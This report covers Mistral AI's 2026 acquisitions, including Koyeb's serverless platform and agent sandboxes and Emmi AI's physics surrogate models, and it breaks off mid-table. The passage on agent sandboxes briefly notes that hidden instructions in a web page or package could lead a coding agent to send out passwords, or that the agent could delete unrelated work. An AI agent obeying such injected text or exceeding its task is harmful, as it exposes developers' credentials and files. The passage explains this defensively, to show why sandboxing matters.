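# Mistral AI's acquisitions in 2026: from the Davos announcement to five deals

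## What Arthur Mensch said at Davos, and Mistral's position at the time

Mistral AI is a French company that develops artificial intelligence models and sells them, along with software and computing power, mainly to large businesses and governments. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in April 2023. It grew for almost three years without buying another company. Between February and November 2026, it announced the purchase of five smaller companies: Koyeb, Emmi AI, Pimento, New Material and SkipLabs. Mensch, the chief executive, had hinted at acquisitions in a television interview on 22 January 2026, during the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland.

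### The interview

Mensch was talking to Bloomberg TV, and the news agency AFP reported his comments on the business in a story that Citizen Digital ran as *French AI firm Mistral expects Ksh.150 billion in 2026 revenue* (2026). On revenue, he said, "We should cross a billion by the end of the year." He expected Mistral to spend about the same amount during 2026 on chips and the infrastructure around them. On acquisitions, he said "we are in the process (of) looking at a few opportunities".

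Mensch said Mistral was "looking at" opportunities, which did not commit the company to any acquisition. AFP and Maddyness, a French site that covers start-ups, both reported that he did not specify sectors or locations. Neither account includes a budget, a target size or a date.

Coverage that day focused more on Mensch's opinion of Chinese AI than on his remark about acquisitions. Slashdot's *China Lagging in AI Is a 'Fairy Tale,' Mistral CEO Says* quotes the opening lines of a report that led with that opinion, and TahawulTech's *Mistral head suggests that China is not behind the West in AI* mentioned acquisitions only in its final sentence. His argument about China has some bearing on Mistral's plans, however. Mensch said that Europe should not rely on Chinese open-source models in critical applications, and that Mistral had to be able to create its own models and sell them to enterprises.

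At another Davos event that week, covered in Axios' *"There's a little more friction" as businesses race to adopt AI* (2026), he said that companies that boast in public about adopting AI quickly often struggle with it in private. If customers cannot get the models working, a model developer has a reason to buy companies whose staff can help them. Linking this motive to his remark about acquisitions is guesswork, but at least one later deal, New Material, fits it well.

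Mistral announced the Koyeb deal 26 days after the interview. Companies rarely go from a first conversation to a signed purchase contract that fast, so Koyeb was probably already one of the "few opportunities".

### What the billion measured

Mensch's forecast was less precise than the headlines suggested, because he didn't name a currency in the quoted remarks. AFP interpreted the figure as euros and TahawulTech as dollars. A billion euros is nearly $1.18 billion at the rate of about 0.85 euros to the dollar used in Techzine's *Mistral AI secures its first acquisition with Koyeb*.

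A bigger doubt is which kind of revenue was meant. Booked revenue is a company's total recorded sales over a year. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is current subscription and contract income scaled up to a year. The annualised run rate is a similar measure, which PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* explains as the previous month's sales multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, both ARR and the run rate are well above booked revenue. If monthly sales rise in a straight line from $33 million in January to $83 million in December, the company ends the year with a run rate of about $1 billion but has booked only about $700 million.

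AFP wrote of a billion in revenue "this year", which sounds like booked revenue. Three weeks later, Mensch told the Financial Times that the target was $1 billion of ARR by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. The Davos quotation alone doesn't settle which measure he meant there, but ARR seems more likely, since "cross" suits a rate that passes a mark during the year. ARR was also still the measure in September 2026, when Mistral was on track to reach the target, according to a report on Euronext's site.

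Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets. For Mistral, that means mostly data centres and AI chips, which are used to train models and to run them to produce answers (inference). A billion euros of capex was more than three times the recurring revenue Mistral had reported the previous autumn, and close to 60% of the money it had raised in its latest funding round. That left little room for expensive acquisitions unless Mistral raised more money or paid partly in its own shares. It raised $830 million of debt in March 2026, according to VentureBeat, and then €3 billion in a September funding round, which it announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

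### Mistral in January 2026

Mistral's three founders came from the research laboratories of Google DeepMind and Meta. Mensch runs the company, Lample is chief science officer and Lacroix is chief technology officer. They built their early reputation on open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run. Customers of a closed model send their prompts to the developer's system, so an open-weight model suits a bank or ministry that wants to keep its data on its own servers.

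Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* that Mistral, like almost every developer of open-weight models, does not publish its training data. It also sells proprietary models, and critics accused it of abandoning its principles when it made some of them available through Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2024. Mensch answered that Mistral shares the weights and many of its findings but keeps some trade secrets because they are part of what it offers paying customers.

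By the time of the interview Mistral sold a good deal besides models. Mistral AI's dated list of announcements begins with a first small model in September 2023, followed by a platform for developers that December and an assistant, Le Chat, in February 2024. Most of the business products came in 2025:

- Le Chat Enterprise, the assistant for companies, in May
- Mistral Code, a programming assistant, in June
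- Mistral Compute, a cloud infrastructure service, also in June
- AI Studio, for building and running AI applications, in October
- Devstral 2, a coding model, in December, together with a command-line tool called Vibe

Vibe is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Mistral later extended the name to its main assistant, previously called Le Chat.

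Mistral earned money by licensing models to companies for their own uses and by selling subscriptions to the enterprise and consumer versions of Le Chat, according to Maddyness. Customers in March 2025 included the insurer Axa, the food company Mars and the network equipment maker Cisco. By February 2026 Mistral had more than 100 enterprise clients.

Growth had been very fast, though the published figures mix currencies and measures:

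| When | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Run rate of $20 million | PYMNTS, from the Financial Times |
| 2025, before the September funding round | Annual sales probably above $100 million | The Decoder, from the Financial Times |
| September 2025 | ARR of €300 million | Maddyness |
| February 2026 | Run rate above $400 million | PYMNTS, from the Financial Times |

The second row comes from The Decoder's *Europe's Mistral AI likely surpasses $100 million in sales amid global growth*, which also put Mistral's staff at around 250. The September figure is about $350 million at the exchange rate above. If the September and February figures are both right, growth may have slowed over the winter and would have to pick up again for Mistral to reach a billion by December.

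Most of the money for all this came from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines chip factories depend on. On 9 September 2025 ASML (2025) announced that it was investing €1.3 billion in Mistral as the lead investor in a €1.7 billion round. It received a stake of about 11%, and its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, got an advisory seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee. The two companies also agreed to explore using AI in ASML's products, research and operations. École Polytechnique (2025), where Mensch and Lample studied, listed the chipmaker Nvidia, the American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the French public investment bank Bpifrance among the existing shareholders who took part.

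The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, about twice its 2024 valuation of €5.8 billion. This made it the most valuable AI start-up in Europe, though the leading American developers were worth hundreds of billions. The €11.7 billion appears to be a post-money valuation, which includes the money raised in the round, because ASML's €1.3 billion investment is 11.1% of that figure, matching its stake.

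The politics of the 2026 Davos meeting helped the case for Mistral, a European supplier whose models run on the customer's own machines. The meeting took place during a standoff between Europe and President Donald Trump over Greenland. On the day of Mensch's interview, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's digital chief, warned there against depending on one country or one company in critical fields.

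### From "not for sale" to buyer

A year earlier, on 21 January 2025, Mensch told Bloomberg TV at Davos that Mistral was "not for sale" and was working towards an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares on a stock exchange. "Of course that's the plan," he said when the interviewers raised the idea.

Berthelot and Lacqua (2025), in *French AI champion Mistral isn't for sale, CEO Mensch says*, compared Mistral's €600 million round of 2024 with the $6.6 billion that OpenAI had raised that October, and reported that Anthropic was in advanced talks to raise $2 billion at a $60 billion valuation. Mistral also had no technology giant behind it to guarantee a supply of chips, as Goldman observed two months later. Small laboratories in that position are natural acquisition targets. Mensch said that Mistral had plenty of money, but conceded that competing at a larger scale could take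 more.

In March 2025 Mensch corrected his IPO remark, telling Goldman that Mistral was not preparing to go public. He had meant that the company intended to remain independent, and that an IPO was the natural path for an independent company "at some point". In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that Mistral did not need to list that year because it had easy access to debt.

Mistral's aim of staying independent was the same in both Davos interviews. At the time of the first, the talk had been of someone acquiring Mistral. A year later, with ASML's investment and a much larger business, Mistral could buy other companies to gain skills it lacked.

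### The five deals

A definitive agreement is a signed contract to buy a company, but the purchase is complete only when ownership passes, which lawyers call closing. Koyeb told its users that it had entered into a definitive agreement to join Mistral, and Mistral AI's *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (2026) uses the same term for Emmi AI. The law firm DORDA wrote that Emmi's team would move across "upon closing", so that deal was not complete on the day of the announcement. Mistral expected the team to arrive that same month, but this does not confirm that the sale went through.

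Some of the purchases look like acqui-hires, which are acquisitions made mainly for the staff. The clearest case is SkipLabs, whose six engineers form a new team at Mistral called Language. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral rachète SkipLabs et crée une équipe dédiée aux langages* (2026) noted that Mistral had not specified which products would use their work, or when. New Material's staff also become a new unit, Solutions Design, according to FrenchWeb's *Avec New Material, MISTRAL veut maîtriser le passage du modèle au produit* (2026). Koyeb looks less like an acqui-hire, since Mistral wanted its working cloud platform as well as its people.

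Pimento, which generates advertisements with AI, is harder to classify. *Mistral investit des millions pour racheter...une boite de pub* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that Mistral wanted Pimento's developers for Vibe. *Mistral makes third acquisition of 2026* (Kitson, 2026) interpreted the deal as Mistral's entry into online marketing campaigns, which would make Pimento's product more important.

Sources also disagree on smaller details. Techzine reported that 13 Koyeb employees were joining Mistral, while IO+ reported 16. Mistral's web page about Emmi AI is dated 23 May, but *Mistral AI acquires Latvian-co-founded physics AI platform Emmi AI* (2026), from Latvia's investment agency LIAA, shows that the announcement came on 19 May.

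The dates for Pimento, New Material and SkipLabs in the table are those of the cited press reports. "Unconfirmed" means the source reports that a deal was signed or announced, but not that ownership was transferred.

| Date | Target and base | Staff joining | Stated purpose | Completion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2026 | Koyeb, Paris | 13 or 16, including three co-founders | Strengthen Mistral's computing infrastructure | Unconfirmed; definitive agreement, staff due in March | Techzine, IO+ |
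| 19 May 2026 | Emmi AI, Linz, Austria | More than 30 | Add models of physical systems for engineering and manufacturing | Unconfirmed; definitive agreement, staff due in May | Mistral AI, DORDA |
| 24 September 2026 | Pimento, Paris | Its developers | Strengthen Vibe | Unconfirmed; purchase announced | Belfiore |
| 16 October 2026 | New Material, a design studio | Undisclosed | Design and build tools with customers | Unconfirmed; purchase announced | FrenchWeb |
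| 6 November 2026 | SkipLabs, France | 6 | Develop ways to check code that agents write | Unconfirmed; purchase announced | Le Monde Informatique |

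## Koyeb: running AI applications on Mistral's own cloud

Koyeb runs a cloud platform where developers can put software online without managing the servers. Yann Léger, Edouard Bonlieu and Bastien Chatelard, who had all worked at the French cloud provider Scaleway, founded it in 2020, according to TechCrunch's *Mistral AI buys Koyeb in first acquisition to back its cloud ambitions*. They originally aimed to help developers process data. AI applications, which need expensive chips at unpredictable times, later gave the same approach a bigger market. The company stayed small. It raised $7 million in 2023 from Samsung Next and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI acquires AI infrastructure startup Koyeb* (2026).

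Mistral announced its purchase of Koyeb on 17 February 2026 without giving a price. SiliconANGLE prematurely wrote that Mistral "has acquired" Koyeb, when completion was still subject to closing conditions, as Koyeb (2026) told its users.

Reports differ on whether 13 or 16 people were joining Mistral, probably because they counted the three co-founders differently. TechCrunch counted 13 employees plus the founders. graphic-3d's *Mistral AI and Koyeb* (2026), a blog post that appears to reproduce Mistral's own announcement, gives 16 engineers, including the founders. Techzine included the founders in the 13. The better figure is 16, because two of the three accounts support it and one of those seems to be Mistral's. The whole team was due to join Mistral's engineers in March under Timothée Lacroix.

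### What Mistral wanted from Koyeb

Mistral had been in the cloud business for only eight months. In its June launch announcement, *Mistral Compute* (2025), Mistral promised customers everything from bare-metal servers (whole physical machines with no software layer from the provider) to a fully managed platform. BNP Paribas, Orange, SNCF and Thales were among the launch partners. Bare metal is easier to provide because the customer does most of the work. On a managed platform, the provider has to place, start, scale and repair customers' software, which Koyeb already did. Koyeb was running tens of thousands of applications on bare-metal servers in 10 locations, while Mistral Compute did not take on its first outside customers until March 2026.

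According to the announcement on graphic-3d, Mistral wanted to use the technology to run software on customers' own premises, get more work out of its GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) and serve its models on a larger scale. The announcement also mentions sandboxes for agents and MCP servers, programs that connect AI models to outside tools and data through a common standard. Koyeb expected its platform to become "a core component of Mistral Compute" in the coming months.

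### How serverless computing works

The name is misleading, because serverless computing uses plenty of servers. The customer simply never has to choose, configure or watch them. On a platform like Koyeb's, the process goes roughly like this:

1. A request arrives, for example when someone opens a web page or sends a prompt to a chatbot. If a copy of the application is already running, the request goes there.
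2. If no copy is running, a scheduling program finds a server with the right kind of free hardware.
3. That server starts an isolated environment. Koyeb uses a lightweight virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer with its own operating system, so that one customer's program cannot interfere with another's.
4. The application loads. If it runs an AI model on a GPU, the server also has to copy the model's weights into the GPU's memory.
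5. As demand grows, the platform starts more copies. Koyeb's *Serverless GPUs* lists three possible triggers: requests per second, simultaneous connections, and the response time that 95% of requests stay within.
6. When demand falls, the platform shuts copies down and frees the hardware for someone else.

When the platform shuts down the last copy of an application, the application has scaled to zero and the customer stops paying for computing time. Koyeb's *Scale-to-Zero* documentation page gives the default wait as five minutes without internet traffic, open connections or new deployments. Customers on the more expensive plans can extend the wait to 12 hours, which helps if their application is slow to start.

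Koyeb's engineering post *Scale-to-Zero* (2025) describes two problems with putting idle applications to sleep. Cloud platforms regularly send each application a small test request to check that it is still working. These health checks looked like real traffic, so no application would ever have counted as idle. Koyeb's engineers tagged the checks so that the program that counts incoming traffic would skip them. A sleeping application also cannot answer a health check, so the scheduler would treat it as crashed and restart it. The engineers set up a dummy server to answer on its behalf.

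When a visitor contacts a sleeping application, the first packet of data gets no answer. Standard internet software automatically tries again, and the application is usually running by the second attempt, so Koyeb did not need to build a system to hold requests while the application wakes.

Waking time depends on how deeply the application was asleep. In what Koyeb calls Light Sleep, the platform saves a snapshot of the virtual machine to disk and restores it in about 200 milliseconds. In Deep Sleep, it has to create a new machine, which takes one to five seconds. A website visitor would hardly notice the first delay and would probably put up with the second.

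### Why large models are slow to start

Both of those figures are for applications that run on ordinary processors (CPUs). The delay before a stopped application can respond, called a cold start, is much longer for a large model on a GPU. NVIDIA puts it at up to several minutes on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing applications across many servers. During that time, the GPUs are reserved but do no useful work. If traffic jumps, extra copies of the model may be ready too late to help.

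Koyeb had not solved this by August 2025. Its engineers wrote that snapshots of GPU applications would have to preserve the contents of the GPU's own memory, which not all hardware supported. The AI inference section of Koyeb's homepage nevertheless advertises "sub-200ms cold-start". Further down the page, a similar figure is labelled "CPU cold start". The documentation supports the claim only for CPUs, so customers should not expect a large model to start that quickly.

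The problem looks solvable. NVIDIA tested snapshots on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI whose saved state came to 129 gibibytes. The standard software took 119 seconds to restore it, and NVIDIA cut this to 15 by reading many pieces in parallel. A further prototype loaded the weights separately from eight fast local drives and completed the whole restore in under five seconds. However, NVIDIA's first experimental release did not include the fastest method and worked only for models on a single GPU. Mistral Medium 3.5, which Mistral made the default model in its assistant in April 2026, needs at least four GPUs.

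Another approach is to keep an idle model's weights in the server's ordinary memory. vLLM (2025), the project behind a popular open-source program for serving models, found that waking a sleeping model this way was 18 to 20 times faster than loading it afresh. This works well when several models take turns on one GPU, but the server has to stay on, which gives up part of the saving from scaling to zero.

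### What a serverless GPU costs: an illustrative example

In November 2025, Koyeb (2025) charged $2.50 an hour, billed by the second, for one H100, an NVIDIA chip common in AI data centres. NVIDIA's *Really Simple Pricing* estimates that renting the same chip from another provider, Lambda Labs, costs $1.99 an hour. At that rate, a full day costs $47.76.

The table assumes that the model takes three minutes to load each time it wakes, that Koyeb waits the default five minutes before putting it back to sleep, and that Koyeb charges for both periods because the machine is running.

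| Work done by the GPU | Pattern over the day | Hours charged | Serverless cost | Rented all day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | One continuous block | 2.1 | $5.33 | $47.76 |
| 2 hours | Five minutes of work every hour | 5.2 | $13.00 | $47.76 |
| 2 hours | A 20-second request every four minutes | 24 | $60.00 | $47.76 |
| 20 hours | One continuous block | 20.1 | $50.33 | $47.76 |

If the work runs in a single block, serverless is cheaper up to about 19 hours a day. At the $3.30 an hour Koyeb charged before cutting its price, the threshold would have been about 14.5 hours.

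In the third row, the GPU is busy for only two hours a day, but requests come so regularly that it is never idle for the five minutes it needs to go to sleep. The customer therefore pays the higher hourly price around the clock for a chip that is idle 92% of the time. Serverless is worthwhile only when utilisation is low and the idle time comes in long stretches.

Mistral itself pays for its chips whether or not anyone uses them, so releasing an idle GPU helps it only if another job is waiting. With many customers who are busy at different hours, one usually would be, and Mistral could serve the same demand with fewer chips. On a single customer's premises, fewer jobs share the hardware, so the gain is probably smaller.

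### Why agents need sandboxes

A coding agent runs the code it writes, rather than leaving that decision to the user as a chatbot does. It may also install software from the internet and edit dozens of files before anyone looks at the result. On a developer's laptop, it could have access to everything the developer can open. One mistaken command might delete unrelated work, and malicious instructions hidden in a web page or a downloaded package might get the agent to send out passwords. A sandbox confines the damage to an environment that the developer can throw away. It doesn't make the code correct, which is the problem SkipLabs works on.

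Docker (2026), whose software many developers use to package applications, published a guide to running Vibe, Mistral's coding agent, in a sandbox. Vibe runs in its own small virtual machine, and its outgoing traffic must pass through a checkpoint on the developer's computer that restricts which addresses it can reach. The checkpoint also adds the developer's API key, the secret code that gives access to a paid Mistral account, to outgoing requests. The sandbox contains only a placeholder for the key, so Vibe can't leak the real one if something goes wrong.

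Some sandboxes are less strict. Nine days after the acquisition announcement, Koyeb (2026) published a tutorial on running Vibe in one of its sandboxes. The developer's script creates the sandbox, copies a small web application into it and asks Vibe to add a personalised greeting. It then puts the result online at a public address and finally deletes the sandbox. This setup protects the developer's laptop well, but the script passes the real API key into the sandbox, where Vibe and any code it runs can read it. That is fine for a demonstration but riskier when an agent works with unfamiliar software.

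Agents can also use enormous numbers of sandboxes, since each session should have its own. InfoQ's *Beyond Kubernetes at Modal* (2026) reports that Modal, a competitor of Koyeb, rebuilt its system to run millions of sandboxes at once and create tens of thousands per second. Developers of AI models also need sandboxes for reinforcement learning, which Koyeb listed among the uses when it released its sandboxes in public preview. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times and learns from its scores. If the task is programming, each attempt needs a safe place to run.

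Sandboxes suit Koyeb's technology better than large models do. A sandbox usually needs only a CPU, because the agent contacts its model over the network, and CPU applications are the ones Koyeb can wake in 200 milliseconds. Sandboxes may have been the most immediately useful part of the purchase for Mistral.

### What happened to Koyeb's customers

Koyeb told existing customers on its Pro, Scale and Enterprise plans that nothing would change, and organisations already on the cheaper Starter plan could stay on it. New users would have to choose Pro or above. Koyeb said that a free tier took a lot of work to run and that it wanted to concentrate on larger customers. Billing and support stayed with Koyeb, and nobody needed a Mistral account. Koyeb answered "Not immediately" when asked whether customers' data would move to Mistral.

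The platform has run normally since. Koyeb's *Notice history* shows no downtime for its programming interface from May to July 2026, and 99.5% availability for the system that builds and deploys applications. The one major outage in that period cut connections to the Paris region for 29 minutes in June. Koyeb referred customers to an incident report from Scaleway, its provider there. So three months after the team was due to join Mistral, at least part of the platform still ran on the infrastructure of Scaleway, the founders' former employer.

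In November 2026 Koyeb was still selling the service under its own name, but the newest news item on its homepage was from 27 February, just before the team was due to move. Koyeb had said that the team would work full-time on Mistral Compute, so the old product may only be in maintenance. It is unclear when, or whether, the sale closed. On 1 April the analyst Shih (2026) still referred to a definitive agreement in *Mistral AI acquires Koyeb for serverless platform; building compute infrastructure service*.

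### What entered Mistral Compute

Mistral Compute grew quickly in 2026, mostly in ways that have no visible connection to Koyeb. By September, Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud* was offering customers:

- Mistral's models and selected open models from other developers, with a choice of region for inference
- a priority service with a guarantee of 99.9% uptime
- dedicated NVIDIA GPUs in Europe for training and inference, which customers can reserve for the long term
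- Studio and Vibe, running on the same infrastructure
- monitoring, access controls and encryption with the customer's own keys

Mistral had announced the regional choice, the priority service and the wider range of models on 11 August, in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*. The outside models include some from Z.ai, a Chinese developer. This is slightly at odds with Arthur Mensch's warning at Davos against relying on Chinese open-source models in critical applications, although running them on European servers at least keeps customers' data in Europe.

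The product page doesn't mention Koyeb, serverless computing or sandboxes. Mistral AI's *Changelog*, which lists product changes up to 22 October, doesn't mention Koyeb either. The product page instead describes reserved capacity, which suits customers with steady demand, who have the least to gain from scaling to zero. Mistral also ties customers' access rights to accounts in Slurm, a program that queues long jobs on a shared cluster and is popular for training models. This suggests that the cloud grew out of Mistral's own training systems.

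This is weak evidence that none of Koyeb's technology has moved to Mistral. Companies rarely credit an acquired start-up on a product page, and Koyeb's engineers could have improved how Mistral starts and scales its models without customers noticing. Customers who use Mistral's models through its API already pay by the amount of text processed and never deal with a server. Koyeb could give them a place to run their own applications.

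In November, Mistral presented a new version of Studio in *Build Enterprise Agents, Workflows & Apps in Mistral Studio*. Businesses can use it to deploy agents and applications in the cloud or on their own premises, which is close to both what Koyeb sold and what Mistral said it wanted from the deal. If Mistral has put Koyeb's technology into a product, Studio is a plausible candidate, but the only evidence so far is this similarity.

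### Whether Vibe's sandboxes use Koyeb

At the end of April 2026, about six weeks after Koyeb's team was due to arrive, Mistral introduced remote coding agents for Vibe. Until then, Vibe had mostly run on the developer's own computer. Developers could now start several tasks in the cloud, or move a half-finished one there, and review the proposed changes later. Each session "runs in an isolated sandbox", according to Mistral AI's *Remote agents in Vibe. Powered by Mistral Medium 3.5*. A browser version, Vibe Code Web, followed on 28 May. Mistral AI's *Get started with Vibe Code Web* describes its agents as running in "managed cloud sandboxes".

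None of these documents gives the origin of the sandboxes. They could plausibly be Koyeb's, given the timing and Mistral's mention of sandboxes as one of its reasons for the purchase. Koyeb's standard sandbox came with Vibe already installed, but that was for Koyeb's own customers and doesn't show how Mistral runs its service.

Mistral also seems to have already begun building something similar. The February announcement called Koyeb a good fit for "Mistral AI's sandboxes", which suggests they already existed or were being built. The system that brought Vibe's coding sessions into Le Chat was originally for Mistral's own programmers, then for enterprise customers, and opened to everyone in April. Six weeks is not long for a new team to replace the foundations of a product like that. The first version of the remote agents may well have run on Mistral's own sandboxes, with Koyeb's engineers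 improving or replacing them afterwards, but Mistral has confirmed neither.

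## Emmi AI: models that simulate physical systems

Emmi AI builds models that predict physical behaviour, such as how air flows around a car, how heat spreads through a machine or how a part deforms under stress. Mistral announced on 19 May 2026 that it was buying the company, three months after the Koyeb announcement. Koyeb had brought infrastructure for running models, while Emmi brought a different type of model and researchers who could speak to engineers at aircraft, car and chip companies.

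### The deal

Emmi started in Linz, Austria, in 2024 as a spin-off from NXAI, a local AI research company. Its founders were Dennis Just, Miks Mikelsons and Johannes Brandstetter, who also does research at Johannes Kepler University in Linz. Emmi raised €15 million in a seed round in April 2025, according to Verdict. Tech.eu's *Mistral acquires Austria's Emmi AI* (2026) called this the largest seed round ever for an Austrian start-up. DORDA, which advised Emmi on the sale, listed lawyers for NXAI on the selling side, so NXAI evidently still owned a stake.

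More than 30 researchers and engineers were to join two Mistral teams, Science and Applied AI. Linz became an official Mistral office alongside Paris, London, Amsterdam, Munich, San Francisco and Singapore. Emmi's staff worked in Austria, Germany and Lithuania, and Mistral promised to hire more people locally, according to the announcement LIAA published. Mistral did not disclose the price. Startupbusiness' *European AI hub* reported rumours of a price in the hundreds of millions of euros, mostly in shares.

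The sale probably closed within days. On 27 May Mistral (2026) wrote "we've brought Emmi AI into Mistral", though it gave no closing date.

### How engineers simulate a design

A car maker that wants to know the air resistance of a new body can build a prototype and put it in a wind tunnel. It can also calculate the answer, which usually works like this:

1. An engineer draws the shape in computer-aided design (CAD) software.
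2. A meshing program divides the car's surface and the air around it into small cells. The cells are smallest where the flow changes most sharply.
3. The engineer sets the conditions, such as the speed of the oncoming air and the rotation of the wheels.
4. A program called a solver calculates the pressure and velocity in every cell. It uses the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply the conservation of mass and momentum to fluids. Each cell affects its neighbours, so the solver has to go over the whole mesh many times.
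5. The solver adds up pressure and friction over the surface to get the total forces on the car, such as drag and lift.

For the next design, the engineer starts again. Heat and material stress need different equations, but the procedure is much the same.

Turbulence makes airflow especially demanding to simulate. Air behind a car forms swirls of many sizes, and a mesh fine enough to capture the smallest would need far too much computing power, so engineers approximate. The common method that needs the least computing power calculates the average flow and estimates the effect of the swirls. A more accurate one, large-eddy simulation, calculates the bigger swirls directly. The best method that car makers routinely use combines the two, with averages close to the car's surface and large-eddy simulation further out. It can still require a mesh of more than 100 million cells.

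Mistral estimates that testing one design takes hours to weeks of computing time, so engineers test a handful of variants when they would like to test thousands.

### How a surrogate model learns

A surrogate model is a trained model that approximates the output of a slow simulation. The training data are past simulations, each of which pairs a design, x, with the solver's result, y. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to bring its predictions as close as possible to the solver's results. A common measure of the distance is the mean squared error:

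L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ‖²

Here N is the number of simulations, f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's prediction for design i, and the double bars denote the distance between the prediction and the solver's result across all the points. Training searches for the θ that minimises L. Squaring the difference penalises one large error more than several small ones.

This formula does not include the Navier–Stokes equations. The model learns regularities from examples, and nothing in the formula forces its predictions to obey the laws of physics. But it needs only one quick calculation for a new design, without repeated passes over a mesh. An engineer can use it to rank thousands of designs, then run the solver on the most promising ones. If the solver's results differ from the surrogate's, the engineer can include the solver's results in the next round of training.

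### Emmi's model of the air around a car

Emmi's best-known model is AB-UPT (Anchored-Branched Universal Physics Transformer). *AB-UPT* (Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues, 2025) tests the model on three public collections of car simulations. The most demanding, DrivAerML, contains variants of a single generic car. Each simulation has about 140 million cells in the air and 8.8 million points on the car's surface, and costs roughly $2,000 to run at cloud prices. Emmi's researchers used 400 simulations for training, 34 for tuning and 50 for the final test.

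AB-UPT is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A standard transformer compares every piece of its input with every other piece. For 140 million points, that would mean about 20 quadrillion comparisons at each step. Emmi's researchers avoided this as follows:

1. One branch of the model summarises the car's shape by grouping neighbouring surface points.
2. The program picks about 16,000 random points on the surface and as many in the air. These are the anchors.
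3. The anchors exchange information with one another. Some layers of the model also pass information between the surface and the air, because each affects the other.
4. To predict the flow at any other point, the model compares that point only with the anchors. The other points never influence one another, so the program can process them in batches on a single GPU.

This cuts the number of comparisons for the air around the car by a factor of about 8,500. Choosing the anchors at random also means the model practically never gets the same set of points twice, which makes the 400 training cars harder to memorise.

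The anchors cover a tiny fraction of the mesh, but surprisingly, that is enough. A solver needs a fine mesh to stay stable and accurate, but the surrogate's accuracy levelled off at around 65,000 anchors. With 131,000 anchors, it did better on the training cars and worse on new ones.

Training took about seven hours on one NVIDIA H100, which would cost about $17.50 at Koyeb's November 2025 price of $2.50 an hour. That is less than 1% of the cost of a single simulation.

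The table gives the errors on the test cars as a percentage of the size of the solver's values. Transolver is an earlier transformer designed for physical simulations. Another, OFormer, had slightly lower errors than Transolver for pressure (4.48%) and velocity (6.64%) but a much higher error for vorticity (60.4%). The last column gives the errors for a version of AB-UPT that works from the CAD drawing without a simulation mesh.

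| Predicted quantity | Transolver | Standard transformer | AB-UPT | AB-UPT from CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure on the surface | 4.81% | 4.35% | 3.82% | 4.14% |
| Velocity of the air | 6.78% | 6.21% | 5.93% | 6.64% |
| Vorticity (local spin of the air) | 38.4% | 47.9% | 35.1% | 76.5% |

The CAD version is more useful in practice because making a mesh is slow and expensive. *SMART* (2026), which compares AB-UPT with a mesh-free model, notes that the standard version takes its anchors from the simulation mesh, so someone still has to build one. Alkin and colleagues described the accuracy lost without the mesh as fairly small. That is reasonable for pressure and velocity, but the vorticity error more than doubled.

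Vorticity is hard to predict because it depends on differences in velocity between neighbouring points, so small errors in velocity can cause large errors in vorticity. Another version of AB-UPT calculates vorticity from the predicted velocity instead of predicting it separately. This guarantees that vortex lines never begin or end inside the flow, as the mathematics requires, but the error was still about 31%.

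Car designers mostly care about drag and lift, which AB-UPT predicted with high accuracy. Both are sums over the whole surface, so local errors partly cancel out. *CarBench* (2025), an outside team's benchmark, re-ran AB-UPT's evaluation and confirmed the reported performance, which lends the results some support.

### From days to seconds

Mistral AI said in May that Emmi helps companies "replace multi-day computations with real-time simulations". Alkin and colleagues assumed a price of $3 an hour for each server, so a $2,000 DrivAerML simulation uses around 670 server-hours. That is four weeks on one server, or about a day on a cluster of 28. "Multi-day" is therefore a reasonable description of a detailed simulation on a modest cluster.

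The surrogate is much faster. Alkin, Kurle and colleagues (2025), in *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications*, timed it on a sport utility vehicle (SUV) and on an aircraft with only a fuselage and wings:

| Prediction | Number of points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Drag and lift of the aircraft, from a simple CAD mesh | 200,000 on the surface | 0.6 seconds |
| Pressure and friction on the SUV | 3 million on the surface | 2.1 seconds |
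| Surface and surrounding air, aircraft | 9 million in total | 25.2 seconds |
| Surface and surrounding air, SUV | 48 million in total | 33.6 seconds |

An engineer could change a wing and see its new drag almost at once, so "real-time" is a fair description of that prediction. Predicting the complete flow takes half a minute, which is very fast but not real-time. AB-UPT also predicts a single set of values for each design, so it does not show how the flow changes over time.

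The accuracy was good too, though one published figure is easy to misread. The pressure error for the SUV was 0.0064%, but that is a percentage of total pressure, which includes roughly 101,000 pascals from the atmosphere. The average error was about 6.5 pascals. Air moving at the simulated speed of 30 metres a second exerts only about 550 pascals, so the error relative to that is a little over 1%, which is still good. For the aircraft, the largest error in drag or lift was 2%, even though the error for air velocity was about 12%.

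Mistral's claim about speed holds up well for familiar shapes. The word "replace" is too strong, because someone has to run the slow simulations before the surrogate can learn from them. Mistral was more careful eight days later, when it wrote that traditional solvers would remain for verification and unusual cases.

### When a surrogate pays for itself

Suppose a company has to run S simulations to train and test a surrogate. It then uses the surrogate on n new designs and checks a share c of them with the solver. The total is S + cn simulations, compared with n if it had simulated every design. The two are equal when:

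n = S / (1 − c)

The price of a simulation cancels out. The calculation leaves out the cost of training the model ($17.50) and making predictions (about two cents per design) because both are trivial next to $2,000.

The DrivAerML model needed 484 simulations, including those for tuning and testing. A smaller project might need far fewer. For the aircraft flying at 85% of the speed of sound, Alkin and colleagues cut the training set from 448 simulations to 56 and still obtained high accuracy, although errors rose steadily as they removed data. The middle row of the table assumes 56 simulations for training and another 56 for testing.

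| Simulations needed first | Break-even, no checks | Break-even, 10% checked | Break-even, 50% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
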